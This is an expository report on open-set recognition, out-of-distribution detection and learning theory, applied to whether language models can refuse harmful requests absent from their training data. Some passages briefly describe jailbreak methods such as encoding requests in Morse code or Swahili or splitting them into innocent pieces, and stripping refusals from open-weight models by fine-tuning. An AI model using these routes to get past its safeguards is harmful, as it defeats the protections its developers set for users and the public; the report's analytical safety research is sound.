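# Negative examples, open-set recognition and the refusal of harmful requests never seen before

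## What does it mean to reject something never seen?

A classifier is a program that learns to sort inputs into categories from examples that people have already sorted. Spam filters are classifiers, and so is the software that groups photographs by what they show. Most classifiers use a fixed list of categories, which is a weakness when they meet inputs that nobody anticipated. Researchers in image recognition have studied this problem as open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection. Chatbot developers face a version of it too. A chatbot should answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, but some harmful requests will be of a kind that never appeared in its training. Whether a system can learn to reject such requests without seeing examples of them affects whether developers should delete harmful text from the training data.

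### Unknown inputs in image recognition

*Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2019) uses a classifier for cats, dogs and horses to illustrate the problem. Such a neural network computes a score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100 by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the classifier receives a photograph of a raccoon and computes scores of 2 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for horse. Softmax gives about 11%, 84% and 4%, so the output is "dog". If the raccoon resembled none of the three animals and every score were ten points lower, the percentages would be the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it cannot give "none of these" as an answer.

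*Learning and the Unknown* (Boult et al., 2019) argues that neither of two obvious repairs is enough. The first is to withhold the answer when the top percentage is low, but the system can give an unknown input a high percentage, as it did with the raccoon at 84%. The second is to add a fourth class, "other", and fill it with miscellaneous pictures, but that class covers only the kinds of pictures somebody collected.

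*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the problem its first formal definition. In its illustration, a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with a flat boundary, has learned to tell dogs from frogs and birds. It classifies everything on the dog side of the boundary as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training set, so a raccoon on that side counts as a dog. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all training data "open space" and define open space risk as the fraction of the accepted region that lies there. They define a good system as one that minimises the sum of open space risk and a weighted measure of ordinary error on the training data. Shrinking the accepted region lowers the risk, but it raises the error if the system starts rejecting real dogs.

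They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are the ones the system has to identify. If cat, dog and horse are both the training and the target classes, and no other animals appear in testing, openness is 0. It rises to 32% if ten kinds of animal appear in testing, and to 76% if a hundred do. For almost any problem outside the laboratory, the number of possible classes is very large, so openness approaches 100%.

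Open-set recognition means sorting inputs into known classes and rejecting those that belong to none of them. *Open Horizons* (2025) uses a typical modern set-up. Its system trains on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For each new picture, the system computes a score for each of the six classes and a separate score for how unfamiliar the picture looks. If the unfamiliarity score is above a chosen threshold, the system outputs "unknown". Otherwise, it outputs the class with the best score.

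Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate (the share of inputs that should be rejected that the system flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of acceptable inputs that it flags by mistake). To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random input that should be rejected a higher score than a random acceptable one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

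Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier to which a user uploads a selfie. They regard OOD detection and open-set recognition as mostly the same problem with different research habits. Open-set recognition researchers usually split one image dataset into known and unknown classes and avoid extra training data, while OOD detection researchers usually take the unknown examples from a second dataset, and many allow extra outliers in training. OOD detection researchers call an input near OOD if it resembles the training data, as a picture of wax fruit would for the food classifier, and far OOD if it does not, as with the selfie.

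Yang and colleagues also distinguish two ways an input can be new. In a semantic shift, the class itself is new, as with the selfie. In a covariate shift, the class is familiar and only its appearance is new, as when someone uploads a pencil sketch of a hot dog. Normally the classifier should reject the selfie but still label the sketch correctly, so a detector that reacts to anything unusual is unsuitable.

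In this report, a positive training example is one labelled as acceptable, and a negative example is one labelled as something to be rejected. Many papers on AI safety use the terms the other way round because they treat harm as the thing to detect, just as a medical test is positive when it finds the disease. This report keeps its own definitions even when discussing those papers.

Negative examples are harder to collect than positive ones. Scheirer and colleagues quote a remark by Zhou and Huang, adapted from Tolstoy, that "each negative example is negative in its own way". It is easy to photograph a good variety of dogs, but impossible to photograph a fair sample of everything that is not a dog. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes known unknowns, the negative examples that developers have gathered, from unknown unknowns,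 which appear only when the system is in use. Developers can easily train a system on known unknowns, but it is much less clear how far this helps with unknown unknowns.

### Where a language model can stop a harmful request

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that produces text. Developers train it in two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and so picks up grammar, facts and many forms of writing. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not yet work well as an assistant. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples, and by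 rewarding it for answers that people rate highly.

Developers can deal with harmful requests at three points. Before pretraining, they can use pretraining data filtering to remove harmful text, either whole documents or single tokens (words or pieces of words), so that the model never learns from it. During post-training, they can use refusal training to teach the model to decline certain requests. Its typical side effect is over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Once the model is in use, they can add a safety classifier, also called a guard model, which is a second model that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful.

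Each of these points involves negative examples, because somebody has to decide which documents to delete, which requests the model should decline and which messages the guard should block. Data filtering keeps negative examples away from the language model, but the people who build the filter still need some.

### Three senses of "never seen"

An image classifier usually has one training set, so it is fairly clear what it has never seen. A language model has at least two, which differ greatly in size and content, so a request can be new to refusal training even though pretraining covered it well.

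The mildest case is a new wording of a known harm. For example, refusal training may have covered requests for bomb-making instructions in plain English, but a user asks for them in Morse code or Swahili, or splits the task into innocent-looking pieces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists all of these as jailbreaks, meaning ways of getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Many current models resist most of them, but people keep finding new ones, and one public effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so the report describes a cycle of new attacks followed by new defenses. In image recognition terms, this is covariate shift, because the harm is the same but its appearance has changed.

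A harder case is a kind of harm that pretraining covered but refusal training left out. Suppose the refusal examples deal with weapons, drugs and hacking, and none concerns forging ownership papers for a stolen painting. The pretraining text will still contain court reports, novels and newspaper articles about art fraud, so the model has material that connects the request with wrongdoing but no example of declining it. If it refuses, refusal has generalized from the harms in the examples to one outside them. Refusing a request in Swahili for bomb-making instructions is closer to passing a translation test, and it is little evidence that the model would also refuse the art forger.

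A subject can also be absent from both pretraining and refusal training. Only the wording of a request on that subject can then signal harm to the model. Researchers create most such cases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medicine out of the pretraining data of a series of models, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. But removing a subject completely is hard. They give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that learned some basic French from occasional short phrases in its English training documents.

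A model has still seen a subject that was filtered out of pretraining if its refusal training includes questions about it. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of pretraining and then included medical questions in refusal training, and their token-filtered models could still learn to refuse them. Because refusal training supplied the negative examples that pretraining lacked, the result leaves open what happens when a subject is missing from both.

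### Wu's argument against filtering

In a short blog post from May 2021, *Filtering vs finetuning*, Jeff Wu, a researcher who worked on fine-tuning, questioned whether removing harmful text from a model's training data would stop the model from producing such text. His example was a model that should not produce racist writing. Even if developers delete every racist document they find, a user can still ask for an essay defending an openly racist thesis. The remaining data still includes plenty of essays and perhaps statements close to the thesis, and the quality of what the model writes depends on how well it generalises from them. Filtering also doesn't teach the model a better response.

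Wu preferred to keep the racist text in the data and to use pretraining for "learning knowledge" and fine-tuning for "learning behavior". In fine-tuning, the developers would encourage the model to argue against the thesis when a user asks for the essay. That is a rebuttal, not a refusal, but the same reasoning applies to refusals. In what he called a very imperfect analogy, Wu compared this to raising a child, who should learn about racism and then how to combat it instead of growing up sheltered from it.

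Wu granted that fine-tuning is more work than filtering. It takes good data, probably made with human involvement, and somebody has to decide what the model should do. With filtering, a developer can err on the side of deleting too much. Wu saw this convenience as part of the problem because it lets the developer put off deciding which behaviour is wanted. That behaviour may hardly occur in the remaining text, and people may disagree about what it should be.

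Wu then made two predictions about what would happen as models improved, offering them as intuitions without experiments. He expected filtering to work less well, because better models would infer the intent behind a racist essay even if they had seen no similar intent in pretraining, while fine-tuning would work better, because those models would need fewer examples to learn the values their trainers wanted to teach. He had no strong opinion about what developers should do at the time, agreed that pretraining data needed improvement, and disclosed that fine-tuning was part of his job.

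The argument contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that removing a kind of text from the training data does not stop a capable model from producing it. The second is that it is easier to teach a model to respond well to a harm if the model has already learned about it. The second claim has some support from later experiments, in which models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity, but Rathi and Radford's results on medicine are evidence against it.

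One argument against Wu is that a model cannot reveal what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that a model that does not know how to build a bomb is unlikely to help someone build one "even if it never refuses bomb-related prompts". On this view, it hardly matters whether the model can recognise the request. The argument is most appealing for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A user can run such a model without any safety classifier and can remove its refusals with a little fine-tuning. Adding knowledge the model never had should take much more fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) set out to test this hypothesis in the paper behind the post, also called *Deep Ignorance*.

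Wu and EleutherAI chose different things to filter. A racist essay needs an attitude and a common form of writing, which a fluent model can put together from ordinary text. A working bomb design or laboratory protocol depends on particular facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar division. They speculate that the need to "understand" a harm applies to propensities, such as toxicity or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, and not to precise knowledge. This seems a sensible reading of the evidence they had. But if Wu's first prediction holds for facts as well as attitudes, the division will become less useful as models get better at working out what is missing.

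A model that was kept ignorant of a subject can also be given the facts later. EleutherAI tested its filtered models on biology questions with and without the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The models scored close to chance on the questions alone, but nearly matched a model trained on unfiltered data when they were given the summary. A user can paste such a document into a request, and a model with a search tool can fetch one itself. The model can then help, and unless a separate safety classifier blocks the exchange, the only remaining safeguard is the model's own refusal, on a subject its developers had kept out of its training.

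## Can a limit be learned from allowed examples alone?

A developer who removes a harmful subject from both the pretraining data and the refusal training is relying on the model to infer what is unacceptable from acceptable text alone. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can infer from examples, has dealt with a simplified version of this problem since the 1960s. Most of the theorems are impossibility results. They show what assumptions a useful refusal system would need, but they don't rule one out.

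### Guessing a set from its members

Work on this question begins with Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe Gold's set-up as a game between an algorithm, the learner, and an adversary who tries to make it fail. Both know a possibly infinite list of candidate sets. Gold's sets were languages, made up of strings of text, but they could also be sets of numbers or acceptable requests. The adversary secretly picks one set and shows the learner its members one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must eventually show every member. After each example the learner guesses which set it is, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. The learner identifies the set in the limit if all its guesses after some point are correct, even if it doesn't know when it has reached that point.

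Suppose the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. The learner has seen 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. These examples fit {1, ..., 5}, every larger finite set and the set of all positive whole numbers. If the learner guesses {1, ..., 5}, the next example may be a 6, which would prove the guess wrong. If it guesses the set of all positive whole numbers and the true set is {1, ..., 5}, no further example will contradict the guess.

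For this list, the adversary can defeat any learner. It shows the number 1 over and over until the learner guesses {1}, then shows 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then moves on to 3, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, the adversary keeps repeating the numbers shown so far. This is a valid way to present a finite set, and the learner has failed to identify it. If the learner makes every expected guess, the adversary ends up showing every number, so the right answer is "all numbers" and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

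A learner that has seen 1 to 5 needs only one negative example, 6, to identify the set as {1, ..., 5}. Gold showed that negative examples let the learner find the right set in general, provided the adversary must eventually present every item, member or not, and label it correctly. The learner can guess the first candidate on the list that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the right one differs from it on some item, and the learner rules that candidate out for good once the item appears.

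Allowed examples can be used to show that a candidate set is too small, because sooner or later one of them falls outside it, but never that it is too large. For a system that has to refuse some requests, a set that is too large means a policy that lets through requests it should stop, which is the error that matters most for safety.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which lists allow identification from members alone. Her condition, which Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) restate in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, is that every set on the list has a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that no smaller candidate inside the set fully contains. Once the learner has seen a set's tell-tale, it can guess that set without the risk that the true one is a smaller candidate inside it. In the example, the number n alone is a tell-tale for {1,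 ..., n}, since any candidate that contains n contains everything below it. The set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite group of numbers also fits into {1, ..., m}, where m is its largest member. Without "all numbers" on the list, the learner could succeed by always guessing that the set ends at the largest number it has seen.

Few lists of any interest meet the condition. Even the list of regular languages fails it, although these are just the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. A list with finitely many candidates always meets it, but there may be no upper bound on how many examples the learner needs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of two candidates, all strings and all strings of even length. The learner can guess "even length" until a string of odd length turns up, then switch to "all strings". This works in the limit,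 but the adversary can hold back the first string of odd length for as long as it likes, so no fixed number of examples is enough.

### Checking a model's output

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a language model. Karbasi and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could detect hallucinations after seeing only correct statements. In their game, an adversary picks K, the set of correct statements, from a list of candidate sets. It also picks a set G, which represents everything a language model would output. The detector receives the members of K one by one and can check whether particular statements are in G. At each step it outputs whether G contains anything outside K, and it succeeds if its answers are correct from some point on.

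The same mathematics applies if K is the set of acceptable outputs rather than true ones. The detector is then a monitor that is given only acceptable text and has to determine whether a chatbot ever produces anything else.

Their first theorem is that detection is possible for exactly those lists that allow identification. One direction is fairly simple to prove. Given a learner that identifies K, a detector can compare the learner's current guess with G, checking one more item at each step. Eventually the guess becomes correct and stays correct. If G contains something outside K, the detector reaches that item after finitely many steps and reports it.

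The other direction builds a learner from a detector. At step t, the learner takes the first t candidates and keeps those that contain all the examples so far. It runs a copy of the detector on each remaining candidate, treating the candidate as the output of a language model, and guesses the first one in which the detector finds no errors. Among the candidates listed before K, the examples eventually eliminate those that lack some member of K, and the detector eliminates those that contain all of K and something more, so K becomes the first one left. On Gold's list, for example, a detector examining a model that outputs every number would have to report errors if K is {1, ..., 5} and none if K is all numbers. No detector can do this for every K on the list, because it could then be used to win Gold's game, which no learner can do.

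Karbasi and colleagues then let the detector see negative examples. The adversary must now present every possible statement, labelled by whether it is in K. With these labels, detection is possible for every list. The detector reports errors if the model would output any statement labelled incorrect so far, and otherwise reports none. They see this as theoretical support for post-training on human feedback, and describe negative examples as essential to reliable detection.

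This second theorem is much weaker support for negative examples than it first appears. The detector only looks up each negative example and never generalises from one to another. If a chatbot produced the forged ownership papers requested in the previous section, the detector would not detect this until the exact text of one such paper had appeared with the label "unacceptable". Ten thousand labelled bomb recipes would not help. The guarantee depends on every example eventually appearing, which never happens in practice. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it can cope with wrong labels.

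They assumed error-free data and unlimited computing power so that the impossibility result would reflect the task itself and not the limits of current technology. These assumptions strengthen a proof that a task is impossible, but they make a proof that it is possible less informative about real systems.

The first theorem concerns a verdict on a whole set of outputs, whereas a refusal is a decision about a single request. In the limit, that decision is trivially easy to learn from positive examples. The system can reject a request until it appears among the allowed examples and accept it from then on. This rule is eventually right about every request, whatever the list of candidates, but it is useless for a chatbot, which would refuse any question that was not in its training data word for word. The theorem therefore shows that acceptable text alone cannot, in general, establish that a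 system which also answers new questions stays within the limit. It does not show that a model trained on acceptable text must comply with some harmful request.

### Negative examples of some harms but not others

Real developers have some negative examples, but nowhere near all of them. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies a learner in a somewhat similar position. The learner sees examples from a set K, which might be fluent English, and from a harmful set H, each labelled with the set it came from. The sets can overlap, since plenty of harmful text is fluent English. The learner has to identify the safe set, which is everything in K that is not in H.

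They prove that harmful examples do not always make identification possible. In their construction, K is the set of all integers. The even numbers from 0 upwards are harmful, and the learner must work out how many negative numbers are harmful too. As soon as the learner guesses that none are, the adversary reveals that −1 is harmful. When the learner revises its guess to include only −1, the adversary reveals −2, and so on. If the learner at some point fails to make the expected guess, the adversary stops adding harmful numbers and the learner is wrong from then on. If the learner always makes the expected guess, every negative number turns out to be harmful and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

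Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to negative examples that the learner may never see. Their construction does not really support this, because in it the learner eventually sees every harmful number. Another cause they mention fits better. An example from K may later turn out to belong to H, so the learner never has a positive example it can rely on. In this construction every number is in K, so the examples from K carry no information, and the learner has to work out the harmful set from its members. This is Gold's problem with the harmful set in place of the allowed one, so examples of harm alone are no better at fixing the limit than examples of acceptable behaviour alone.

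The lack of negative examples does itself cause problems, as Gold's list shows. If the adversary can also show zero and the negative numbers, all labelled "not in the set", the learner has infinitely many negative examples but still cannot tell {1, ..., 5} from the set of all positive numbers, because every candidate excludes zero and the negative numbers. A negative example is useful only if some of the remaining candidates include it and others exclude it.

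The label on 6 also excluded every larger number, though none had been mentioned, because every candidate on the list that lacked 6 also lacked 7, 8 and everything above. Similarly, one refusal about bombs would cover the art forger too if every policy the model might learn that forbids bomb-making also forbids forgery, but not if one of those policies allows forgery. For a language model, the closest thing to the list is probably what pretraining has taught it about which requests belong together. The theorems cover arbitrary lists, so experiments are needed to find out how much this knowledge helps.

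### Why producing acceptable text is easier

The impossibility results may seem odd, given that language models learn to write correct English almost entirely from examples of English. Kleinberg and Mullainathan resolved this by changing the task. At each step, their learner only has to produce a string it has not yet seen, rather than name the set K, and it succeeds if from some point on all its strings belong to K. They call this generation in the limit and proved that it is possible for every list of infinite sets that Gold's game allows.

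They illustrate the difference with evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers, some with a starting point and others that run forever in both directions. Suppose the learner has seen 7 and 10. It cannot tell whether the sequence begins at 7, begins at 4 or has no beginning, and more examples will never settle whether it has one. But any such sequence that contains 7 and 10 also contains 13, 16 and 19, so the learner can produce those numbers without knowing the exact sequence.

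In other cases, the candidates that fit the examples share no other strings, so the general method is more complex. At each step, the learner goes further down the list and drops every candidate that lacks one of the examples. It then keeps each remaining candidate that is contained in all the remaining candidates before it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call these candidates critical, and they form a chain in which each one contains the next. After enough examples, K joins the chain permanently, because the examples have eliminated every earlier candidate that does not contain it. The learner then produces strings from the last critical candidate it has reached, which is either K or a part of K, though the learner never finds out which.

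The learner may lose breadth as it moves down the chain, producing strings from a smaller and smaller part of K. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that the definition permits this, since the learner may leave out valid strings as long as it produces no invalid ones. For example, a chatbot that answered every message with a newly worded apology would satisfy the definition. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) also showed, in *Language Generation*, that even for simple classes of languages the number of examples needed may exceed any bound that a computer could calculate.

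A generator can avoid borderline cases because it determines its own output. A system that decides whether to refuse must judge every request users send, including the borderline ones. A model's ability to write well is therefore no evidence that it has learned the limit of what is acceptable.

Generation also loses its advantage once the learner has to avoid a harmful set. Anastasopoulos and colleagues require it to produce new strings that are in K and outside H, or to output a special symbol if there are no such strings or only finitely many. They prove that an algorithm able to do this in every case could also solve Gold's identification problem. In the proof, the learner compares two candidate sets A and B by presenting A as the language and B as the harmful set. If the generator finds a string in A that is not in B, then A is not contained in B; otherwise it is. The learner can use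 these tests to order the candidates, smaller before larger, and always guess the first one that fits the examples. This keeps it from guessing too large a set, which was the difficulty in Gold's game.

They do find that safe generation is possible when every candidate for K has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H. The learner can then assume the smallest K and the largest H that fit the examples and still have strings left to produce. Without this assumption, the same caution can leave it with nothing to produce even though safe strings exist, which is the mathematical counterpart of over-refusal. Safe generation is also possible when only finitely many strings of K are harmful. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude informally that a very broad definition of harm can make the task unsolvable, while a narrow one, such as all strings containing the word "bomb", is easy to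 respect. But a rule about one word would also block a history of the Second World War and miss most descriptions of explosives, so the definitions that are easy to respect may not be the ones developers want.

### When the same input can be acceptable or not

Results in the limit ignore how many mistakes a system makes along the way, and they treat one mistake in a billion as a failure if it keeps recurring. Theories of OOD detection use probabilities and finite samples, which is closer to how engineers judge a detector. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, assume that acceptable inputs come from one probability distribution and inputs to reject from another. All training examples come from the first. In use, a share α of the inputs comes from the second, and the developer knows neither α nor the second distribution. The risk of a classifier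 is its average error over both kinds of input:

risk = (1 − α) × error on acceptable inputs + α × error on inputs to reject

If there is only one class of acceptable input and every mistake counts as 1, the first error is the false alarm rate and the second is 1 minus the catch rate. With several classes, the first error also includes mistakes such as calling a cat a dog.

Fang and colleagues call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough acceptable examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest risk that any classifier of the permitted type could achieve. The algorithm must do this at a guaranteed rate for every pair of distributions under consideration and every value of α.

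No algorithm can meet this standard if the two distributions overlap, meaning that some inputs can come from either. Suppose acceptable inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and inputs to reject are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Half of each kind falls between 0.5 and 1, where nothing distinguishes them. If 10% of all inputs should be rejected, a classifier that accepts this middle region has a risk of 0.05, while one that rejects it has a risk of 0.45. If 90% should be rejected, the two risks swap. The training examples contain only acceptable inputs, so they look the same in both situations. An algorithm that accepts the region is therefore 0.40 worse than the best classifier in the second situation, and one that rejects it is 0.40 worse in the first. Accepting half of the region makes an algorithm 0.20 worse in both, and more training examples do not reduce any of these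 gaps.

Fang and colleagues show that overlap also prevents a guarantee for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on α. To get the best AUROC, a detector has to give high unfamiliarity scores to the part of the acceptable region where outliers also occur. That part depends on the outlier distribution, and the detector cannot identify it from the training examples.

Overlap is stricter than resemblance because the inputs must be identical. A picture of wax fruit resembles a picture of real fruit, but the two files differ, so a good enough classifier might separate them. A nurse and a poisoner, however, can ask about the lethal dose of a painkiller in the same words. If the developer wants to answer one and refuse the other, the text alone is not enough to tell them apart, and negative examples would only help the developer choose which mistake to make more often.

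### Why separate inputs may still not be enough

A developer might avoid overlap by labelling each text as acceptable or not, whoever sends it. Fang and colleagues proved that learning can still be impossible for families of classifiers with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible in ordinary classification, where the training data includes both kinds of example, but it isn't enough when the data includes only allowed examples.

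They conjectured that it would be enough for the family also to contain a classifier that made no mistakes. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved this with a family whose VC dimension is only 1, and showed that the impossibility remains even if the learner may use any classifier.

The reason is close to Gold's. Imagine that acceptable inputs are spread evenly over all numbers between 0 and 1, and that everything to reject lies outside that range. Now imagine instead that the acceptable inputs are a billion particular numbers scattered between 0 and 1, and that every input to reject is the same number, somewhere in the gaps. A learner with a thousand examples cannot tell these situations apart. To avoid false alarms in the first, it has to accept nearly the whole interval, but in the second that means it almost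 certainly accepts the one number it should reject. A larger sample doesn't help, because there could be a trillion acceptable numbers instead of a billion. The full interval corresponds to "all numbers" in Gold's game, and the scattered points correspond to the finite sets.

Garov and Chaudhuri quantify the failure by showing that, for any learning rule, there are distributions without overlap on which its expected risk is at least α(1 − α). If half of all inputs should be rejected, this lower bound is 25%, compared with a risk of 50% for tossing a coin.

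### Assumptions that make detection learnable

These theorems assume that the learner must succeed against every conceivable outlier. Learning becomes easier when some outliers are excluded. Garov and Chaudhuri also relax what counts as learning. In uniform learning, a fixed number of examples must be enough to reach a given accuracy, whatever the distributions. In non-uniform learning, the number of examples may depend on the distributions, but the learner must still stop at some point and produce a classifier of the required accuracy. Their results are as follows.

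| What the learner may assume | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of known size between acceptable inputs and outliers | Possible | Possible if the acceptable region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and one of the two distributions is smooth to a known degree | Possible | Possible if the acceptable region has a known maximum width |
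| No overlap, and the acceptable region is convex (no dents or holes) | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and acceptable inputs have a probability density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

The gap assumption is the easiest to understand, and it amounts to a definition of far OOD. Suppose every outlier lies more than τ from every acceptable input. The learner can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. The catch rate is 100% from the first example on, because no outlier can be that close. The false alarm rate starts high and falls as examples fill the acceptable region. The learner can work out in advance how many examples it needs only if the region has a known maximum width.

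This method follows a general procedure that Garov and Chaudhuri describe, which accepts an input only if it would not be an outlier under any possibility consistent with the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner did much the same when it produced 13 after seeing 7 and 10. Both are safe because they accept or produce only what must be allowed given the examples, and both work only if the assumptions are strong enough to imply that something beyond the examples is allowed.

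When outliers may come close to acceptable inputs, as in near OOD, an assumption of smoothness replaces the assumption of a gap. Smoothness limits how quickly a distribution's density can change from place to place. If the distribution of outliers is smooth, they cannot concentrate right beside an acceptable input, so accepting a small enough neighbourhood of each example lets few of them through. If the distribution of acceptable inputs is smooth, the learner can estimate its density and accept only the places where it is high enough.

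Knowing that the acceptable region is convex, with no dents or holes, is enough to learn it from acceptable examples in one dimension but not in two. Anything between acceptable examples is also acceptable, so the learner can draw the tightest convex outline around the examples and accept everything inside. In two dimensions, however, nearly all the acceptable inputs might lie on the edge of a circle. A polygon drawn through any finite number of points on the circle touches it only at those points, so the classifier would reject nearly every new acceptable input. This cannot happen if the inputs have a probability density, because the edge of a convex region then has zero probability. But the density can be concentrated arbitrarily close to the edge, so no fixed number of examples is enough for every density.

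Fang and colleagues proved that standard neural networks can learn to detect arbitrary outliers that don't overlap with acceptable inputs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10^7,400 different values. One way to satisfy the theorem would be to accept only the images in the training set, which works once that set contains nearly every acceptable image that will ever come up. This is the same kind of guarantee that Karbasi and colleagues obtained by labelling everything, and it is about as impractical.

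More realistically, a developer might know that the acceptable inputs follow one of finitely many distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each of these distributions, a single classifier must be close to the best possible both on the acceptable inputs and on every collection of outliers that might accompany them. Another result assumes that acceptable inputs and outliers together cover a known region fairly evenly, and that some classifier of the permitted type makes no mistakes. Outliers then cannot be confined to a tiny gap, and an area without acceptable examples is likely to belong to them. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

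Each of these assumptions is partly about the outliers or about where the acceptable region ends, so the learner must get it from somewhere other than the examples. A learner cannot tell from a thousand photographs of food how far away the nearest photograph of something else will be. For images, a developer can often make a reasonable guess, or choose a representation in which different kinds of picture lie far apart. For requests to a chatbot, someone would first have to find a measure of distance that puts harmful requests far from harmless ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that practical detectors succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks happen to have such favourable properties, and because the detectors face average cases rather than the worst an adversary could devise.

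## How well do classifiers detect unknown classes?

For each picture, a classifier trained only on known classes computes a list of numbers called features, which summarise what the picture looks like, and then a score for every class. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to tell from these features and scores whether a picture belongs to none of the classes. Their methods now catch most pictures from unknown classes that look nothing like the training data, but they often miss more than half of those that resemble it.

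### Limiting the accepted region

Scheirer and colleagues wanted to limit open space risk, the share of the accepted region that is far from all training data, because training examples are evidence only about inputs near them. To correct the support vector machine that mistook a raccoon for a dog, they proposed the 1-vs-set machine. It adds a second boundary, parallel to the first and on the other side of the known dogs, then shifts both to balance open space risk against errors on the training data. It accepts only inputs between the two boundaries, so it can reject a raccoon on the far side of the dogs.

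*Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out that the slab between the boundaries still extends forever in every other direction. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) describes a more general solution, in which a score falls with distance from the known examples and the classifier rejects everything below a threshold. This makes the accepted region finite. But distance is hard to measure. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel, so most later methods compare numbers that a neural network computes from the pixels.

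### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, applied this idea to a network's class scores. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the final softmax step of a trained network and leaves the rest unchanged. It treats an image's scores as a pattern. For example, an image of a hammerhead shark normally gets high scores for other sharks and for whales, and low scores for baseballs. For each class, OpenMax averages the patterns of all correctly classified training images and measures each image's distance from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a statistical model of extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. OpenMax uses this distribution to convert a new image's distance from the average into a probability p that the image is an outlier for that class.

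For a new image, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and lowers the scores of the top α classes (10 in the experiments). The score of the class in place i becomes:

new score = old score × (1 − p × (α − i) ÷ α)

The points taken from all the classes become the score of an extra class, "unknown". Softmax then turns all the scores into percentages, and the system rejects the image if "unknown" comes first or if the winning percentage is below a threshold. (The formula printed in the paper has 1 − p where the text around it calls for p, and would leave the scores of distant images almost untouched.)

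The raccoon scored 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse, and softmax alone labelled it a dog at 84%. If α is 3 and p is 0.9 for every class, the dog score falls to 1.6 and the cat score to 1.4. The horse score stays at 1 because horse ranks third, so α − i is zero. The 3 points removed become the score for "unknown", which now gets a probability of 63%, against 16% for dog.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a widely used network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes from the ImageNet collection. Their 80,000 test images included 15,000 from 360 other ImageNet categories and 15,000 "fooling images", artificial patterns that mean nothing to people but that the network labels with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, about 4% of the total, and did especially well on the fooling images. But they acknowledged that OpenMax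 was unlikely to reject an unknown class that closely resembled a known one, such as another species of shark, because the score patterns would be too similar. They also chose α and the other settings by testing them on known images and a sample of unknown ones, so the method uses some negative examples even though the network never trains on them.

### Softmax probability and energy

A simpler method is to use the top softmax percentage itself as the score:

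maximum softmax probability = e^(highest score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

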